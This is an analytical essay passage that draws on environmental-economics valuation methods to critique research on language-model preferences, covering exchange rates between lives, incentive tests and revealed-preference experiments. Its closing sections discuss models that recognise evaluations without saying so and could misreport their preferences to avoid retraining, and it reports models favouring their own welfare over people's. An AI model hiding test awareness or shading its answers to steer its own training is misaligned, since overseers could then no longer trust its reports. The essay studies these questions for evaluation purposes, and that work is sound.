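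A second version should put both quantities in the same prompt. If a model clearly prefers saving 200,000 birds to saving 2,000 but would give up the same sum for either, its choices reflect the larger benefit only when the two are presented together. Which version matters more depends on how people use the model. An assistant that ranks a list of proposals is given the quantities together. One that approves or rejects each proposal as it arrives is given only one quantity at a time, and could approve the same budget for saving 2,000 birds as for saving 200,000.

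## Embedding effects and exchange rates between outcomes

Another problem with contingent valuation is that people often value part of a package of goods about as highly as the whole package. How stated values change with quantity also matters for language models, because researchers have used this relationship to calculate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another.

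### Paying as much for a part as for the whole

*Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) challenged contingent valuation with a telephone survey of Vancouver-area residents. Bishop (2018) describes the design in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*. One group said what they would pay for a long list of environmental services, including parks, wildlife protection, clean air and preparation for disasters. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that share to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. The table shows the average stated payments.

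| | Started with all services | Started with disaster preparedness | Asked only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The median sums that the groups offered for whatever they valued first did not differ significantly, although the full list contained everything the other groups were valuing. People offered $123 for rescue services alone but only $14 for them as part of the full list. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded from this embedding effect that such surveys give a public good an arbitrary value, which depends on what other goods it is grouped with.

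They suggested that respondents were paying for moral satisfaction, the warm glow that also worried the NOAA panel. If one worthy cause provides about as much of this feeling as another, people will offer similar sums for a long list of causes and for a single cause on it. Bishop asks why the first group didn't buy more satisfaction by also naming a large sum for disaster preparedness. The instructions may partly explain this, because the $14 was a share of a sum the respondents had already named, so they had to leave some of it for parks, wildlife and clean air.

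Experiments with ordinary goods also count against moral satisfaction as the main cause of embedding effects. Bishop cites two laboratory studies in which people paid real money for private goods, such as restaurant vouchers in one and orange juice and pens in the other. Both found embedding effects, though people rarely buy such goods for moral satisfaction. When the researchers in the second study gave the goods to charity instead, the effect disappeared, which is the opposite of what we would expect if moral satisfaction were the main cause.

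Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran eleven experiments on embedding and related effects. The results pointed to prominence, in which the kind of good dominates people's judgment and the amount has little influence on what they offer. Explanations based on a warm glow, limited budgets or people treating the question as a request for a contribution generally did not fit the results. The prominence explanation could also apply to a language model, since it doesn't require the respondent to feel anything.

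### The adding-up test

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, shared the NOAA panel's view that survey answers should at least be consistent with one another. They favoured the adding-up test, which requires that

value of A + value of B once A is provided = value of A and B together.

Suppose someone would pay at most $40 to clean up a river, or $30 to clean up a nearby lake instead. Once the river is clean they have somewhere to swim, so cleaning up the lake is worth only another $15 to them. They should then offer $55 for both. This is less than the $70 total of the separate amounts, but it is consistent because the river and the lake are partly substitutes. The test allows for this by measuring the lake's value only after the river is clean.

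The two sides must match because paying the maximum for something leaves a person exactly as well off as before. If this person pays $40 for a clean river and then another $15 for the lake, they are neither better nor worse off than at the start, so $55 is the most they would pay for both. The researcher has to ask the second question as if the person had already spent the $40, because otherwise the loss of income could explain a mismatch.

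Someone who offers $42 for both has responded to the larger amount, as a scope test requires, but the offer is $13 below the correct total of $55. Moral satisfaction would cause this kind of failure. If a person gets $35 worth of good feeling from answering a question and values each clean body of water at $5, they will offer $40 for the river, $40 for the lake once the river is clean, and only $45 for both.

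Diamond and Hausman wrote that they knew of no survey that had passed such tests, and concluded that existing methods were unsuitable for assessing damages. Hausman had edited a book of research done for Exxon, so this conclusion also came from one side of the legal dispute.

In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) applied the adding-up test to a package of water quality improvements. They valued the parts incrementally, as the theory requires, and used a procedure meant to encourage truthful answers. The values of the parts still did not add up to the value of the package. They concluded that either the survey had failed to get truthful answers or people's true preferences do not follow standard economic theory.

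The economist John Whitehead disputed this result in several papers. *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality”* argues that the survey did not carry out the test as economic theory requires. *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates* also criticizes the data. The share of people willing to pay should fall steadily as the price rises, but here it fell slowly and unevenly and was still substantial at the highest prices. The estimate of average willingness to pay therefore depends heavily on the statistical method. With three other methods, the value of the package differed significantly from the sum of its parts only once.

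Whitehead (2024) later admitted, in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, that this criticism was wrong to treat overlapping confidence intervals as evidence that two estimates agree. For example, estimates of $100 and $130, each with a margin of error of $20, have overlapping intervals, but the margin of error for their difference is about $28, so the $30 gap is significant. Whitehead then recalculated the intervals by another method and found them so wide that the sum of the parts lay inside the interval for the whole. This weakens the claim that the survey failed the test, but the data are too imprecise to show that it passed.

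Both sides again had financial ties. Whitehead says BP funded the work of Desvousges and colleagues against the method after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Whitehead had consulted for the state of Florida on damages from the same spill.

Defenders of contingent valuation attribute embedding effects to vague descriptions, to substitution between goods, or to people having less to spend after paying for other goods. Vague descriptions best explain the Vancouver results. Someone who hears about improved rescue services over the telephone doesn't know how large the improvement is, and may imagine a bigger one when it is the only item on offer. The other two explanations are weaker, because it is hard to see why cleaner air would make a rescue crew much less useful, and $136 is only about a third of one percent of a $40,000 income.

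Economic theory also permits some embedding. Bishop cites work by Carson and Mitchell showing that a good's value can legitimately depend on when in a sequence people value it. But other economists, including McFadden, thought some of the differences in published surveys were too large to be credible.

### From fitted values to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues used the response to quantity to compare the value that a model puts on different groups of people. Each outcome described a number of units of some good, such as lives saved in a particular country. They fitted a value for every outcome from paired comparisons, as before, and then fitted a curve for each group:

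value of N lives = a · ln(N) + b.

Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, b is the value of saving one life. The slope a measures how strongly value depends on the number of lives saved, and saving ten times as many always adds 2.3 × a. The curve assumes that going from 100 lives to 200 adds the same value as going from one to two.

To find an exchange rate between groups X and Y, set their values equal. If the two groups have the same slope,

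a · ln(N of X) + b of X = a · ln(N of Y) + b of Y,

and therefore

(N of Y) / (N of X) = exp[ (b of X − b of Y) / a ].

Using this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The model ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. They also reported that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They called these values morally concerning and noted that the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

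The formula divides by the slope, so a weak response to quantity makes the ratio larger. In every row of this table, the value of one life in group X is 2.3 higher than the value of one life in group Y. With a spread of 1 for both outcomes, the model would choose to save one person in X over one in Y about 95 percent of the time.

| Slope a | Value added by ten times as many lives | Lives in Y equal to one in X |
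|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 10,000 |

A ratio of 100 to 1 can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives. With a slope of 0.05, a gap of only 0.23 produces that ratio. The model would then have only a slight preference for X over Y when one life is at stake in each, choosing X about 56 percent of the time. The same arithmetic inflated Gemini's willingness to pay for the hotel club.

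If a model really would let 99 people die to save one, the remedy depends on whether the cause is prejudice or insensitivity to numbers, though the difference matters little to the 99. Training the model to treat nationalities equally would address prejudice, but insensitivity to numbers would also distort decisions that have nothing to do with nationality.

Unlike the fitted values, the ratio does not depend on the scale's zero or unit, because changing the zero shifts both values of b equally and changing the unit multiplies the gap and the slope by the same factor. But the ratio gives a single exchange rate only if the slopes are equal. Suppose X has a slope of 0.5 and a b of 1, while Y has a slope of 1 and a b of 0. One life in X is then worth 2.7 lives in Y, but 100 lives in X are worth only 27 in Y, so the model favours X in small emergencies and Y in large ones.

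Mazeika and colleagues left out any group whose fitted curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. This removes erratic responses to quantity but not weak ones. If a model's values don't change with quantity at all, a horizontal line fits them perfectly, but the exchange rate would be infinite or undefined.

Some of the rates also go beyond the quantities in the questions. For the wellbeing of individuals, the amounts ran from roughly 0.1 to 10 years of healthy life, a hundredfold range, but the chart of the resulting exchange rates has a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. A researcher could find a rate within the tested range without fitting any distances, because it is the point at which the model is indifferent, but a rate of 1,000 to 1 depends on extending the curves to amounts that the model never compared.

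### A choice of whom to save, or a piece of news?

The prompt asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun parts of the experiment argued that this wording can mean "Which news would you rather hear?" With the options in one order, GPT-4o mini chose receiving $30 over saving a Muslim from terminal illness 68 percent of the time. Its explanation described the benefits of the money without mentioning that the person would die. When the critic swapped the options, the model almost always chose to save the life.

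News about one person can also carry information about other people. The critic gave the example of someone recovering from malaria. This is good news in Nigeria, where the disease is common, but in the United States it also suggests that there may be an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian report without valuing a Nigerian's life more than an American's.

To rule out this reading, the critic rewrote the template so that each option stated what happened to both groups. For example, in one option 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and in the other 600 Christians die and 500 Muslims are saved. GPT-4o mini now chose the life over the $30 more than 99.9 percent of the time, whichever option came first. In full reruns of the religion and nationality comparisons, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both showed much smaller differences between groups, though the exchange rates were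 still not exactly 1 to 1.

Mantas Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately asked about news relative to an assumed baseline. The new template describes different states of the world, so one would expect different values. Mazeika could not reproduce the preference for $30, and pointed out that nearly all the sums of money were at the bottom of the fitted ranking. Mazeika also thought the malaria example did not apply, because people die of terminal illness in every country. A version that described the patients as people "who would otherwise die" had given very similar results.

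Mazeika added that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, and compared the two sets of values to quick and considered judgments. The NeurIPS version of *Utility Engineering* does not report this result, but it does acknowledge that the prompts let each model assume its own baseline. If a model's baseline already includes a cure for cancer, for instance, the model might assign little value to news of one. Mazeika and colleagues say they found little distortion from this in practice.

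Mazeika's reply is a better defense of the measurement than of its published description. If the question is about news, the fitted values measure how much GPT-4o values pieces of news, which doesn't establish that it would give up ten American lives to save one Japanese life. The version with "who would otherwise die" is closer to a choice between patients, but it still doesn't state what happens to the group in the other option.

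The critic's rerun has a weakness too, because the new template may have changed how the model responds to numbers. Putting 600 deaths next to 500 deaths encourages the model to compare them, which could raise the slope. If the slope doubled and the gap between groups stayed the same, a rate of 100 to 1 would fall to 10 to 1, even though the model would prefer one group's lives as strongly as before. Reporting a and b separately for both templates would show whether the preference had weakened.

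The ranking of the groups is therefore better supported than the size of the ratios. The ratios shrank with the new template and, by Mazeika's account, with reasoning. Exchange rates also varied by a factor of 2.47 for the typical pair of outcomes when Trhlik and colleagues changed the writing task.

### Tests of parts and wholes for language models

Mazeika and colleagues ran a test resembling an adding-up test, in which models compared lotteries, such as one with a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. If a model maximises expected value on its own scale, the value it gives this lottery should equal the average of the values it gives the two prizes. The difference between the two figures tended to be smaller in more capable models.

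The same trend appeared when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the value of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should equal the average value of victories by the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. This is a kind of nesting, since the broad outcome contains the narrower ones. But only one candidate can win, so the test doesn't show whether the value a model places on two good things happening together equals the sum of their separate values.

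Another check is to describe the same group in two ways. A later rerun of the exchange-rate method on newer models included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". Claude Haiku 4.5 valued the lives of undocumented immigrants more than 40 times as highly as those of native-born Americans, but ranked illegal aliens below native-born Americans. The two labels refer to largely the same people, so these rates must partly reflect the tone of the words.

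A full adding-up test could measure value in money, like the scope test proposed for language models. A researcher would find the sums that a model treats as equal to cleaning up a river, a lake, and both. The prompt for the lake would state that the river is already clean and that the budget has paid for it. Asking thousands of questions would avoid the wide margins of error that made the river and lake survey hard to interpret, though the researcher would still need to describe each good in several ways.

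Exchange rates between lives need their own version of the test. If ten American lives are worth one Japanese life at every scale, saving ten Japanese and ten American people should be worth as much as saving eleven Japanese people. If the model instead treats the mixed group as equal to twenty Japanese people, the 10 to 1 rate does not apply to decisions that save people from both countries.

Separate rates should also be consistent with one another. If one Japanese life equals two Italian lives, and one Italian life equals five American lives, then one Japanese life should equal ten American lives. Rates calculated from curves with a common slope always pass this test, because the gaps in b add up. The test is informative only if the researcher finds each rate directly, by varying the numbers of people until the model chooses each option equally often.

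## Whether hypothetical choices predict behaviour

Answers can pass every consistency test and still predict behaviour poorly. Someone who says in a survey that they would pay $50 for a cleaner river doesn't have to pay it. They may say so to look generous or to please the interviewer, or without thinking about what else the $50 could buy. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has consequences.

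### The size of the bias

To measure the bias, researchers ask some people what they would pay for a good and have others actually pay for it. In 28 studies that elicited both values in the same way, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35. A few studies found much higher ratios, which helps explain why many economists believe people overstate values by a factor of two or three. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which pools 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates that people overstate values by a factor of two.

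Hypothetical bias varies from survey to survey, so researchers can't remove it by dividing every estimate by the same factor, and it can distort comparisons between goods. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) uses 131 studies to investigate what causes the bias and how to reduce it.

### Remedies and their record

The most direct remedy is to give answers real consequences. A researcher asks twenty questions, draws one at random and carries out whatever the respondent chose. Someone who prefers a mug to $4 but claims the opposite has a one-in-twenty chance of getting the $4 instead of the mug, and can't gain anything by lying. The method works only for goods that the researcher can hand over, which rules out a coast without oil spills. It also doesn't make people consistent, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects reversed their preferences even when they played the bets for money.

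A less expensive remedy is a "cheap talk" script, which warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them not to. Across 67 studies, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019) found that such scripts lowered stated values by about 20 percent on average, although they did not work everywhere. A 20 percent cut would reduce a 35 percent overstatement to 8 percent, but a value stated at twice its true level would still be 60 percent too high. Scripts may work only by hinting that the researcher wants lower numbers, in which case they would lower accurate answers too.

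Researchers can instead ask everyone who says yes how certain they are, for example on a scale from 1 to 10, and count the uncertain answers as no. With a suitable cut-off, the stated total can match the total people actually give. But researchers have to know the real payments to find that cut-off, and the same cut-off may not work for a different good.

### Why a vote can reward the truth

In 2007 the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued that the important distinction is whether respondents believe their answers may influence something they care about. If they don't, no answer is better for them than any other, and economic theory can't predict what they will say. If they do, telling the truth is in their interest for some questions but not for others. Questions of the first kind are called incentive compatible.

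Suppose a town will clean up a lake and charge every household $50 if a majority votes for it. A resident who values the clean lake at $80 affects the result only if the other votes are tied. In that case, the resident gains $30 by voting yes and nothing by voting no. In every other case the vote makes no difference, so the resident can't do better than an honest yes. By the same reasoning, someone who values the clean lake at $30 can't do better than an honest no.

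Now suppose the town asks residents to name the most they would pay. If the first resident expects the town to go ahead when the average answer exceeds $50, and then to charge everyone $50, the resident does better to write $1,000 than the honest answer of $80. If the resident expects to pay whatever they write, they do better to write $10 and hope that the neighbours are more generous. The researcher can't tell which rule the resident had in mind.

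A yes-or-no question doesn't guarantee honest answers. When a charity asks whether people would donate $50 to clean the lake, anyone who likes the idea has an incentive to say yes, because that encourages the charity to start a campaign without obliging them to give. A vote on whether everyone must pay avoids this problem, which is also why the NOAA panel favoured that format for surveys about oil spills. Researchers can control a question's wording more easily than respondents' beliefs about the survey. They can ask people whether they think it will influence policy, but those who think so may differ in other ways from those who don't.

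### Forecasting a railway

A more demanding check is to predict what people will do and then see whether they do it. McFadden's team did this for San Francisco's BART railway, and its forecast was nearly exact. The team fitted its model to journeys that people were already making and paying for, by car and bus, and then added BART as a new option with its own fares and times. The result is therefore evidence that a random utility model fitted to real choices can predict how people will choose when a new option is added, but not that a model fitted to hypothetical choices would have done as well.

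The equivalent test for a language model would be to estimate its values from paired comparisons, publish a forecast of what it will do in ordinary use, and check the forecast against records of that use. Studies so far have compared stated preferences with behaviour in experiments. This is easier, but it does not settle what would count as a real consequence for a model.

### What could be at stake for a language model

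People can spend the money an experimenter pays them, but a language model has no bank account and usually keeps no memory of a session after it ends. Researchers have therefore tried other stakes. They have made an outcome in the world depend on how well the model works, made the model carry out the task it picks, charged it coins inside a game, and counted how often it retries a failing action.

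Carson and Groves's condition concerns what the respondent believes, so a promised donation gives a model an incentive only if the model believes the promise, whether or not it is true. A researcher could draw one of the model's answers at random and donate $10 to the charity it picked. But the model would have to take this on trust, which it wouldn't do if it thought the prompt was fiction, and it would also have to care about the charity.

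### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models care in this sense in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, released in June 2026. They fitted a Thurstone scale for each of seven models in each of four domains. Three domains were about saving members of different religions, nationalities or animal species, and the fourth was about political policies. The scales predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9 percent.

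The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, seeing each pair in both orders but not the promised outcomes.

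Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether anything in a prompt could change the quality of the work. They added an appeal to try as hard as possible, called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", or promised to fund something harmful. The table leaves out ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
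| High-ranked outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |
| Appeal to try hard | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" | "Skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The preferred outcome had no detectable effect. It didn't clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal to try hard did in 25. The appeal lengthened the failure reports by 66 words on average, compared with 1.6 words for the preferred outcome. Larger gaps between the two outcomes on the fitted scale did not reliably help, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

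The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. Counting each tie as half a win would bring the 51.2 percent closer to 50. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but not with one nearly as large as that of a direct request.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in choice experiments are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere. They therefore argue that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. They did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

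The harmful outcomes complicate this conclusion, because they did make the models' work worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and they removed outright refusals before the analysis. The poorer work may have been a milder form of refusal. Alternatively, these causes may be so far below everything else on the models' scales that only they were bad enough to affect the work. Fitting them on the same scale as the other outcomes would help to separate the two explanations. Low-ranked policies such as a total ban on abortion did not make the work worse, which is some evidence for the first explanation.

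### Missing motives or constant effort

Zhou and Ackerman's explanation is that the stated preferences are not motives. But a model might have motives and still work equally hard whatever the reward. A surgeon can care deeply about a charity and still operate no better on a day when the fees go to it. Developers train assistants to do good work without promising them anything, so an assistant may adjust its effort to its instructions and ignore the reward. The models' response to the appeal to try hard shows that they could do better work, but not that they would do so to get something they wanted.

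Both explanations predict the same result for essay quality but different results for decisions. If a model's preferences are not motives, they should not influence which task it takes on or whom it helps. If the model's effort is merely constant, its preferences could still influence those decisions, just as a surgeon who always works equally hard can still choose where to work.

Evidence on models' decisions favours the explanation that their effort is constant over the explanation that they lack motives. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effect on task performance. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of each of two models that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose.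 Pushing the activity along this direction while the model read a task had a large effect on which task it then completed, so the direction can steer behaviour as well as predict choices. The direction may belong to a persona rather than to the model itself, because its ranking of harmful and harmless tasks flipped when the model played an evil character.

Other evidence suggests that effort isn't entirely constant. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to send bitcoin to different recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts each model made before giving up. In separate sessions, the models rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between ratings and attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With about fifteen recipients, a correlation has to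 exceed roughly 0.5 to be unlikely by chance, so only Claude's result is clear. Betley and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory.

The link was stronger in a task where preferences should have had no influence. A user asked the model to pick one of two weekend activities completely at random. How often GPT-5.5 picked each of 100 activities correlated at 0.82 with how much it had said it liked them. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model was given a clock from which to derive a random choice, because it often decided what an odd or even time would mean after seeing the time. With a tool that tossed a coin, the correlation was close to zero.

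These ratings predicted behaviour in a different session with different instructions, which a habit of answering survey questions would not explain. But they may not reflect the model's own tastes. GPT-5.5's ratings of how good each activity would be for the user predicted its picks almost as well, with a correlation of 0.80, so it may have been picking activities to help the user.

### Making models do what they choose

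In economics, revealed preferences come from real purchases, but research on language models uses the term more loosely. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes revealed preferences as what models choose in highly contextualised scenarios. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their decisions in concrete cases. For example, a model says whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life for five, and then decides whether to divert a trolley that it supposedly controls. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley decision is just as hypothetical as the stated principle. A gap between the two answers shows that the wording matters, as it did in earlier experiments, but does not show that models act differently from how they say they would.

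Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. This held even when the tedious and creative answers would have been equally long, so a wish to write less can't explain the difference.

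The models also chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. By the fitted scale, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues call their design incentive compatible because a model that misreports its preference has to do the task it likes less. People find dull work unpleasant, but nobody knows whether converting another 20 temperatures is unpleasant for a model. The design also has a practical advantage, since an agent's choice of tasks is worth predicting whatever the reason for it. To measure hypothetical bias, the researchers would also have needed to offer the same choices without requiring the work.

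Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, added costs and rewards to the choices. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Each model then explored four virtual rooms containing letters that it could read and answer. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, another held criticism of the model, and the other two held coding problems and repetitive tasks. In some sessions, entering the favourite-topics room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite-topics room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table gives the average number of letters read per session in these two rooms, with the favourite topics first.

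| | No coins | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Of the three models, Opus 4's stated interests best predicted what it read, even when reading about them was expensive. Sonnet 4 followed its interests when this was free, but rewards drew it to the criticism. Sonnet 3.7 had named favourite topics as readily as the others, yet it read about them hardly more often than chance. Tagliabue and Dung see a notable degree of agreement between words and behaviour overall, but the table supports this for Opus 4, only partly for Sonnet 4 and hardly at all for Sonnet 3.7.

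Each model had only ten sessions per condition, and it is doubtful that the models treated the coins as money. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room with criticism, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. It may have preferred coins to conversation, or it may have taken increasing the number as the goal.

Models' answers to hypothetical questions can also differ from their behaviour in games with other players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, using both their answers to standard one-off questions and their moves in strategic games. Both weights were higher in the questions. Hypothetical bias often makes people's answers more generous too. But a game also requires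 a model to anticipate its partner's moves, so the lower weights don't necessarily mean that its answers to the questions were insincere.

### Preference tests by a developer

A developer could give a model's answers greater consequences than an outside researcher can, because it could act on them. Anthropic has reported tests of its models' preferences in several system cards, which it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers which tasks the model preferred and how it traded its own welfare against other aims. According to a summary, *Task Preferences*, the model chose a measure for its own welfare over a minor gain in helpfulness 83 percent of the time, more often than any other model in the comparison.

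Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness to the user above its own circumstances. A commentary on the card, *fable and mythos model welfare*, adds that Mythos 5 cited the user's benefit in 73 percent of its choices and that the size of the stakes made strikingly little difference. Surveys about birds showed the same weakness in scope tests. If Anthropic promised a model to carry out one of its choices, drawn at random, and then did so, these questions would come close to the economists' method of real payment.

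### When the model suspects a test

All these experiments assume that the model believes its situation is real. If it recognises a test, it may conclude that no sponsor will fund anything and that nobody needs the 40 temperatures. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and does not always mention it.

In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot runs, where the critical letters challenged Opus 4's values more directly, the model often remarked that it might be in a test. It made no such remarks in the main experiment, which used milder letters. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that the milder letters removed the suspicion, but Opus 4 may still have suspected a test without saying so.

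Wang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for their own design, because the models have to do the work whether or not it is a test, and no choice is obviously the right one. This is a fair reply to the worry that nothing is at stake. But a model that suspects a test may also suspect that its developer will read the answers and retrain it. Its answers would then have a consequence other than the one in the prompt, and it could have a reason to misreport its preferences, like the resident who writes $1,000 for a clean lake.

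A developer can look for this inside the model. Anthropic inhibited Mythos 5's internal representations of being evaluated as part of its safety assessment, and it could do the same while repeating the preference tests. Outside researchers could follow McFadden and study choices made in situations that nobody designed as a test. If a coding agent has ten problems to fix and no instructions about the order, its logs show which one it chose first. A scale fitted beforehand to paired comparisons of similar problems should predict that choice.
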